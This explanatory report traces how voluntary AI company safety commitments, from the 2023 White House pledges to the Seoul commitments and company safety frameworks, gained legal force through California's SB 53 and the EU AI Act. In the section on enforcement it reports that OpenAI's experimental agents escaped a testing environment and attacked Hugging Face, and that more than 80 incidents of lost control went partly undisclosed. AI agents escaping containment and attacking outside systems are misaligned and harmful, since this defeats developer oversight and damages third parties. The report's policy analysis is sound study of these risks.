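# How voluntary AI company commitments become public law through co-regulation

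## What co-regulation is and how a promise can gain legal force

In co-regulation, a public authority sets the goals and a legal backstop for an industry, while firms, or a wider group that includes them, write the detailed rules. It falls between ordinary regulation, where the state writes the rules, and self-regulation, where firms write, apply and police their own. Since 2023 the largest developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have made safety promises to governments and published their own safety policies, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have built legal duties around those documents. Many of the promises began as voluntary commitments, which a company makes publicly to a government without any statute requiring them or any regulator enforcing them.

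One OpenAI rule illustrates the change. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December 2023, barred the company from releasing any model that still scored above "medium" for danger after safeguards. The scale ran from low to critical and covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. Throughout 2024 the rule was only a promise. OpenAI wrote it and scored its own models, and no AI statute required the company to comply. In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) still listed the rule as current in an update on its voluntary commitments.

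On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, written to meet new legal requirements, which contains a successor to this rule. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels "is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented that sufficiently minimize risk". The company designates this document as its framework under the State of California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the most powerful AI models. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The 2026 rule is looser than the 2023 rule, which named a score, because it depends on what OpenAI judges acceptable.

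### Which models and documents the laws cover

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Developers cannot measure a model's capability before it exists, so lawmakers use the amount of computation in its training as a stand-in, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). California set its threshold at 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A machine performing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to complete them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). Such models fall under the Act's rules on "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm arising from the most capable general-purpose models.

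California also considers size, imposing its heaviest duties only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Because a fixed threshold can quickly become outdated, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update these definitions.

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The framework sets capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's 2023 version, for example, a model reached "high" on weapons if it would enable anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. California's statute ties the frameworks to "catastrophic risk", which it defines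 as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something on the law's list, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon or evading its developer's control.

### Four kinds of regulation

In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the criminologist John Braithwaite described self-regulation at an Australian drug company. Its American parent sent three inspectors to the plant twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. The company inspectors were also often better trained and more likely to know where problems were hidden. But a firm may be more capable than the state of regulating itself without being more willing, and Braithwaite expected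 managers to ignore most advice that cost money without a short-term return.

Co-regulation involves a public authority in rules that private parties draft. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an early 2025 article on the drafting of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, describes the EU's gradual move to this approach. Large online platforms agreed a code of conduct on illegal hate speech in 2016. A code on disinformation followed in 2018 and was criticized for lacking enforcement mechanisms. A stronger version replaced it in 2022, and the EU's Digital Services Act then gave codes a formal place in the law. The clearest example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It sets the legal obligations, codes of conduct for each sector supply the detail, and a company can follow its sector's code as a formal way of demonstrating compliance.

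Under enforced self-regulation, Braithwaite's own proposal, the government compels each company to write rules suited to its circumstances. A regulatory agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, and citizens' groups can comment before it decides. The company then sets up an independent inspection group at its own expense, and government inspectors audit how tough that group is. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency or face criminal liability. Breaking the approved rules is an offence, and the agency may not approve rules that fall below minimum standards set by the legislature. Ayres and Braithwaite included a revised and expanded version of the article in their 1992 book on responsive regulation.

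Braithwaite used company accounts to show what this would achieve. Most countries required accounts to be "true and fair", a phrase so loose that an accused company could always find an eminent accountant to defend its methods. Detailed rules covering every business would have been unworkable, since a bank and a corner shop keep different books. If each company wrote its own accounting rules and an agency ratified them, the rules could be both specific and suited to the business, and prosecutors would have something definite to enforce. The argument depends heavily on the agency sending vague drafts back, because companies have an incentive to write rules that nobody can prove they broke.

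Management-based regulation, which Cary Coglianese and David Lazer analysed in a 2003 article, requires a firm to plan for and manage a risk but does not prescribe the measures or the result. Such a law might require a food processor to identify where contamination could enter its production line and write down how it will control each point, but let it choose the equipment and temperatures.

These categories overlap in practice. SB 53 is management-based in that it lists ten topics a large developer's framework must address, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased models and incident response, but leaves the developer to set the thresholds and choose the safeguards. The duty to follow the framework, backed by a fine, is enforced self-regulation in the broad sense that each firm writes its own rules and the state punishes breaches, but it lacks the approval step central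 to Braithwaite's model.

### Five routes from promise to law

*Deception.* A false promise can be unlawful even if the company was not required to make it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and a company that advertises safety tests it never runs could face such action. SB 53 prohibits AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and prohibits large developers from making such statements about compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Deception law applies when a company's statements don't match its conduct, so a company can avoid violating it by promising less.

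Under *a duty to follow one's own document*, the law punishes a company for breaking its promise, whether or not anyone was misled. California's SB 53 takes this route, and its reach depends on which document counts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a new compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes the older policy as Anthropic's view of best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI likewise keeps its Preparedness Framework, which it treats as voluntary, alongside its legal one. The statute may still cover these voluntary documents, because it defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and not by the label a company puts on it.

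A promise can gain legal force when an official code counts as a way to comply with a law. The EU took this route with its Code of Practice, a 2025 document for developers of general-purpose models. As quoted in *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance with certain duties until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. A developer that declines to sign is still bound by the Act and must show by other means that it complies. The European Commission also takes a company's commitments under the code into account when setting fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million.

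*The standard of care in court.* Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and US courts often look to custom and published standards to decide what reasonable care was. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force for this reason, and they point to the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It is safer to say that these standards have potential legal weight, and they use similar wording themselves. A court can also decide that a whole industry's usual practice falls short of reasonable care. In a 1932 case, the owners of a tugboat were at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugs did not carry one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. An AI developer could thus match every competitor's safety framework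 and still lose. The larger limitation is that a negligence claim ordinarily can't be brought until someone has been harmed, which is too late when the risk is mass deaths.

A promise can gain legal force when a government makes it a condition of a contract or of market access. A government that buys AI services can write a safety promise into the contract, so that breaking the promise breaches the contract. A government that controls entry to a market can require the same promise before a model goes on sale. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement California's SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want assurance that a model has passed appropriate safety tests before they allow its deployment. Contracts can also weaken public rules. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal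 body and a frontier developer, so a federal buyer could in principle negotiate away a duty that the state imposed.

### Four tests for judging an arrangement

Laws called co-regulation can divide power very differently. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who writes the rule, who can reject it, who checks compliance, and who can change it.

Authorship is the most visible and most disputed of these. In California each developer writes its own framework. In November 2026 a state report recommended that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This is still only a recommendation. However, a company that drafts its own framework does not necessarily control it if an official can reject the draft.

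The power to reject rules should therefore be distinguished from the power to write them. Braithwaite's agency could return a company's rules for being too lenient. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can sue over a missing or non-compliant document, or over a breach, but no official approves a framework before it takes effect. When the state enforces a private rule that nobody can reject, it raises the question of whether the legislature has delegated to private parties the power to decide what the law requires. US constitutional law limits such delegation.

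The body that checks compliance can be different from the one that writes the rules. Under a 1934 statute, the National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry body, inspected its members for violations of rules that a public regulator had written. Braithwaite reported that it inspected 45% of them in 1968, while the regulator inspected only 5.5% of non-member dealers the following year, though these figures don't show how thorough the inspections were. For AI, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their safety practices while empowering public bodies to verify their claims. Publication also lets outsiders check whether companies comply. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments, though only the Attorney General can bring a case for penalties. California has since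 passed two laws to develop a profession of outside checkers. The Governor of California describes one as a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk, and the other as a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

The power to change a rule can undo the rest of the arrangement. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly on the ground that developers could no longer abandon their commitments "quietly". The law still lets a large developer rewrite its framework at any time without a public official's agreement, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees revisions, and material ones go to a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation and to the board of its Irish subsidiary.

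## The White House commitments of 2023 and how well companies kept them

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to urge them to build safeguards into their AI systems. On 21 July those four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, agreed to eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House fact sheet on the second round, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), described the promises as a "bridge to government action".

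The White House published the text without naming its drafters. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* described the process as "coordinated by the White House". The administration also consulted 20 foreign governments. Four days after the July announcement, the law firm Kelley Drye pointed out in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) that the companies had agreed only to commitments they wanted to make, and that other issues may have been dropped. Whoever drafted the text, each company could refuse to sign, so the government could ask for no more than the companies would accept.

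### What the companies promised

The full list, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), mixes specific actions with general aims. Three of the eight commitments are largely checkable from outside a company:

- *Public reporting.* Companies promised a report for every significant new model release within the scope of the commitments. It should cover safety evaluations, limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Anyone can see whether a report exists, although companies could withhold results on dangerous capabilities that they thought irresponsible to publish.
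- *Rewards for finding flaws.* Companies promised to pay or otherwise reward outsiders who report weaknesses in their AI systems, or to add those systems to their existing reward programmes.
- *Marking AI-generated content.* Companies promised watermarks or other records of origin for audio and visual content, and tools to identify content that their own systems had made. Text was not included. The promise also had no deadline, and it covered only systems introduced after a company had developed its watermark, so a company that never finished one would never have to apply it.

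Two more commitments are fairly specific, but outsiders depend on the companies for evidence that they were kept. One is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Companies promised to use internal and external testers and to give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the use of tools and control of physical systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. They did not say how much testing would be enough. The other is the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can use them to run the model. Companies promised to limit access to staff who needed it, store the weights securely and run a programme to detect insider threats.

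The remaining three are vague. Companies promised to "work toward" sharing information on risks with each other and with governments. Outsiders can check whether a company has joined a forum for that purpose, but the text only says that the forum "can" help members share information. On societal risks, companies committed "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children, among other aims. They also promised to support AI development that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, which most of them already had commercial reasons to do.

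None of the eight commitments includes a promise to withhold a model that performs badly in testing. Five months later, OpenAI published a separate document with a rule against releasing models that scored above "medium" for danger. The commitments also don't restrict developers from deliberately publishing a model's weights, because the security promise covers only proprietary and unreleased weights. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in CNAS (2023) commentary that developers should probably face limits on distributing models that could threaten national security.

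The scope was also narrow. The July commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any yet released, which the text said included GPT-4 and Claude 2. These commitments therefore covered no product then on the market. A company could also release a new model that only matched its competitors' best without being bound by them.

That definition would have made little sense for companies well behind the leaders. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied the promises to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. This covered more developers, but the new version also added qualifications. Companies would red-team and share information consistent with their contractual obligations, and would attend to each area of danger "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The relevance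 qualification is sensible, since an image generator does not need the same tests as a model that writes code, but the company decides what is relevant and also negotiates its own contracts.

### No penalty, no monitor and an unclear end date

The commitments carried no penalty for a company that broke them, and the White House appointed nobody to check compliance. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

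Under the text, companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. The White House wrote in July that the commitments were only a first step towards binding obligations. But the text doesn't specify whose regulations count, how much they must cover or who decides. A company could argue that the EU's AI Act or a Californian statute has released it from its promises, and a critic could reply that neither covers the same issues. In practice, a company can probably choose the reading that suits it, because a stated intention is hard to enforce.

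### Executive Order 14110

Part of the move from voluntary commitments to legal duties came quickly. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful models. A president generally can't impose duties on private companies without authority from Congress, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

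Companies would have to tell the government, on an ongoing basis, about three things:

1. their current and planned training of such models, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
2. who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them;
3. how the models performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

The order defined the models it covered by their abilities, such as substantially helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. For reporting, it set a provisional threshold that was easier to apply: more than 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Secretary of Commerce could replace these figures and had to keep them up to date. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power.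 The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

The order made part of the July list a legal duty. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any red-teaming results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These topics closely match four of the five areas in the voluntary commitments. The reporting duty left out the fifth, societal risks such as bias, though other parts of the order dealt with discrimination.

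The order also imposed a different duty from the one companies had accepted voluntarily. They had promised to test their models and publish reports, whereas the order required them to report test results to the government. Until the guidance arrived, this covered only tests they had chosen to run, so a developer that had done no testing on biological weapons would have had no such results to report. The government still gained, because it would learn about training runs before a model's public release and could demand information that companies had previously volunteered.

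President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing another, without a vote in Congress. California later put the same 10^26 threshold into a statute, SB 53, which a new governor can't cancel with a signature. The revocation did not undo the voluntary commitments, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, even though it ended the first binding rules built on them. The federal government returned to voluntary commitments with a White House accord in September 2026.

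### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues also carried out the most detailed check of whether companies kept the 2023 promises. They covered 16 companies, including Apple, which signed in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. The commitment on model weights, for instance, became three indicators covering cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

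The researchers considered only evidence that the companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company received one point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had met it, and zero if they did not. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments, which suggests that a regulator would also have had trouble applying them.

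The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Even OpenAI missed five indicators, including those on reporting its model's limitations and empowering its trust and safety teams.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
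| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for finding flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

The high average for marking content is misleading because it includes companies that received full marks by making no audio or image models. Among the eight that did make them, the average was 84%, which is still the highest for any commitment. The lowest average, for weight security, is uncertain because the paper gives it as 23% in one place and 17% in another. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the table of scores but zero in the text.

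Vague commitments were also easier to score well on. Where the White House had not defined success, the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Research on societal risks, the vaguest commitment, therefore scored well above red-teaming, where only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every listed danger. This gap is not evidence that companies worked harder on societal risks.

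The seven original signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September. Scores differed even more by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, whose six members took the top six places. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fit the early signatories' businesses better. This seems right, since a promise to guard model weights means little to a company that mostly uses other companies' models. A low score can therefore mean that the commitments didn't suit the company's business, not only that the company broke them.

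The study's main limitation is that it measures what companies disclosed, not what they did. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish proof, so a zero may only mean that the researchers found no adequate public document. This matters a lot for weight security, because a company with excellent defences has good reason not to describe them in detail. It matters much less for rewards for finding flaws, which work only if outsiders know about them. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on rewards, most likely because many of them had no clear scheme covering their AI systems.

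The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which the researchers attributed to market incentives, and companies may have red-teamed their models for commercial reasons too. Measuring the effect of the commitments would require knowing what each company did before it signed, and the White House never asked for that information. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report within about six months on what they did to meet each commitment. Anthropic already had a web page matching its actions to its promises, but on such a page the company is still judging itself. Meta, for example, claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond public disclosure.

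### Can a company be punished for a false safety promise?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deception. A company's representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, according to the law firm Reed Smith in *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*.

Kelley Drye argued in 2023 that the White House commitments could meet this test. Senior figures from all seven companies had publicly affirmed them, and several companies repeated them on their own websites. The FTC had already brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes, including the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programmes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. The FTC also considers the overall impression a statement gives an ordinary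 person, so careful wording is not a complete defence. This matters because the fact sheets were firmer than the detailed text. In the September fact sheet, for example, companies commit to testing their systems "before their release", but the red-teaming commitment itself omits that condition.

The case for FTC enforcement is strongest for specific promises, such as the one on external testing, because it is much harder to show that a company failed to "work toward" something. The FTC would also have to show that the promise was material (roughly, likely to affect consumers' decisions). Few people choose a chatbot because of how its developer stores model weights, although a business customer might. Most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, as Kelley Drye acknowledged, so they offer limited guidance on how a court would treat a contested safety promise.

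The FTC has had other priorities. It has warned AI companies to honour their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where" they made them, according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*, but the warning concerned the use of customers' data. Under its chairman Andrew Ferguson, the agency has pursued false claims about how well AI products perform. Inside Privacy's *FTC challenges deceptive artificial intelligence claims* describes one such case, which ended in a settlement with a company called Workado. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on companies that secretly distort their systems' answers for ideological ends. The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major AI providers tell consumers and concluded that the agency may lack a viable basis for enforcement even there.

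State officials have gone further, using their own consumer protection laws. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company had hidden the dangers of ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) called it the first such suit by a state.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is a closer test of safety promises. That July, hundreds of the company's experimental AI agents had escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI repeatedly and misleadingly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, and that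 it failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The investigators behind the suit could obtain evidence that Wang and colleagues could not, because California's Attorney General can subpoena documents. According to the complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state complains that OpenAI still refused to provide detailed information about all of them.

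California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful and unfair practices as well as fraudulent ones, and the state also alleges a public nuisance, so a victory would not necessarily establish that breaking a safety promise is illegal in itself. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law that month in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, a small fraction of SB 53's $1 million maximum, so the total would depend heavily on how a court counts violations. The state is also seeking a court order to change OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits it made from the alleged violations. These demands may matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

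## Company safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic (2023) promised to hold back a dangerous model in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The White House commitments of that July contained no such promise. Anthropic's policy was the first company safety framework, but the idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) recounts. METR, then called ARC Evals, also advised Anthropic on the text. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide for the international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, lists the same approach first among nine practices. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to adopt the approach.

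### How a safety framework works

Under a safety framework, the developer names a danger, sets a capability threshold, tests for it, applies safeguards and decides whether to continue. Anthropic's 2023 policy organised these steps into "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, below the important threshold, level 3.

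Anthropic's policy dealt with catastrophes that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic's examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion that California later wrote into SB 53. Such catastrophes could come from people misusing a model or from a model acting on its own. On misuse, Anthropic began with biological weapons.

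A model reached Anthropic's level 3 if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic excluded other companies' chatbots from this comparison. Otherwise each developer could have justified releasing a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. A model also reached level 3 if it achieved a 50% success rate on tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Unlike this autonomy threshold, the weapons threshold had no number and depended on what Anthropic, advised by biosecurity experts, considered substantial.

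Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who stole the weights could cheaply train the refusals away. Anthropic therefore counted a model as having an ability if extra work costing less than 1% of the original training could bring it out. It promised to test every three months and whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold. This measure counts improvements in training methods as well as increases in computation.

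Because a model could cross the threshold between two tests, Anthropic aimed to make the tests trigger early, with a sixfold margin. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should start to trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units would pass, and the next test would come at 396, four times as much but still below 600. This works only if Anthropic could estimate the margin correctly, and it conceded in the policy that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on what such a model can do.

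Before training a level 3 model any further, Anthropic had to secure the model's weights so that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them and even a state would find it expensive. Before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff, leading experts had to spend at least dozens of hours on each type of threat, trying and failing to get seriously dangerous help from it. Anthropic noted that a model with published weights might never pass this test, since anyone could remove its safeguards.

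Under Anthropic's policy, if a model triggered a test and the security was ready, training could continue. If not, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could conclude that the test had been too cautious and write a new one, but it had to update the policy before resuming. If the model was close to level 3, training would stay paused until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed level 3, the company would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause.

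Anthropic controlled all of these decisions. A designated member of staff reported on compliance every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to keep the company focused on its public mission. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust. The policy also allowed Anthropic, in consultation with government authorities, to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a catastrophe. In Braithwaite's terms, the company had detailed rules of its own and an internal inspector, but no agency approved the rules or audited the inspector.

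Other companies slowly followed Anthropic. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and the start-up Magic in July 2024. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, published in September 2024, counted only these four companies with frameworks.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The 16 signatories, as listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, were:

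- from the United States, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI;
- from elsewhere, Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China).

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris. According to MLex (2025), they were Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. Two large Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed.

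The full text of the Seoul commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), restates all eight subjects of the White House commitments as "current best practices". It adds a duty to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit of February 2025. Eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three outcomes, describe what the companies will do.

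Under Outcome 1, companies commit to identify, assess and manage risks. They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give examples. They also describe their safeguards and what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

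Outcome 2 is that companies are "accountable" for developing AI safely. Its single paragraph calls for them to assign roles and resources and to keep their internal governance under review, so they are accountable largely to themselves.

Outcome 3 is transparency towards outsiders, including governments. Companies promise to publish how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They also promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and the public take part in assessing risks, so a company that involved nobody could comply by saying so.

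The Seoul commitments include no penalties and do not designate a body to check compliance. They also let companies change their approach as the science develops, if they explain their reasons publicly. California's SB 53 later required large developers to write about many of the same topics and set fines for noncompliance.

### Each company sets its own threshold

Each company sets its own risk threshold, so the promise to stop is only as strict as the company makes it. Under the Seoul text, companies should seek "input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but none of these actors has a veto. Each company also decides for itself whether a model's remaining risk falls below the threshold.

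The effect is clearest for biological weapons, which most of the frameworks cover. The wording below comes from the versions METR compared in December 2025.

| Company | Who gets the help | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Significantly help them make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon of mass destruction |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Give meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond the tools available in 2021 |
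| Google DeepMind | Groups with low to medium resources | Add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI |
| Magic | Non-experts, or experts | Let a non-expert make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert make a novel biological threat |
| G42 | Someone with introductory biology experience | Enable them to develop a biological weapon, or help anyone design a much more damaging new one |

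A model could plausibly cross Anthropic's threshold but not Magic's, because significantly helping someone is a lower threshold than enabling them to make a pandemic agent. OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2021 is sensible, because if the baseline rose with every new chatbot, each model would seem to add little danger. But none of these thresholds is numerical, so two honest teams could disagree about whether the same test results had crossed one.

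Some published frameworks also leave out the central Seoul promise. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. It found both in only six, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, and neither in Cohere's. The frameworks from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have no capability thresholds, although the Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk.

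### Who published, and when

The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks the commitments, found that six of the original 16 signatories had fully met them, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The Midas Project (2025) listed Meta, xAI and Mistral among the ten that had not fully met the commitments, and found the risk thresholds vague across all the companies.

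Simply counting documents can mislead. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft that consisted largely of placeholders (Model Republic, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Someone counting documents that month could have marked xAI as on time, but the company's fuller version, dated 20 August (xAI, 2025), came six months after the deadline.

By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two had joined in 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The remaining signatories were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices,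 and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The status of Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is disputed. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed the company as having published a framework and still implementing it. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, relies partly on companies' survey answers, which may explain the difference. By the institute's count, the total would be thirteen.

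The deadline probably had some effect. More than half of the twelve companies announced their frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), after only a handful had appeared in the previous year and a half. But Magic published its framework seven months before it signed anything, and the EU was drafting its own code at the same time, so the Seoul promise can't fully explain the frameworks. Some companies have also changed their policies since publishing them. Anthropic has reached version 3.4 of its policy, according to METR's *Published company policies*, and several leading companies have weakened or dropped their promises to pause, according to reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

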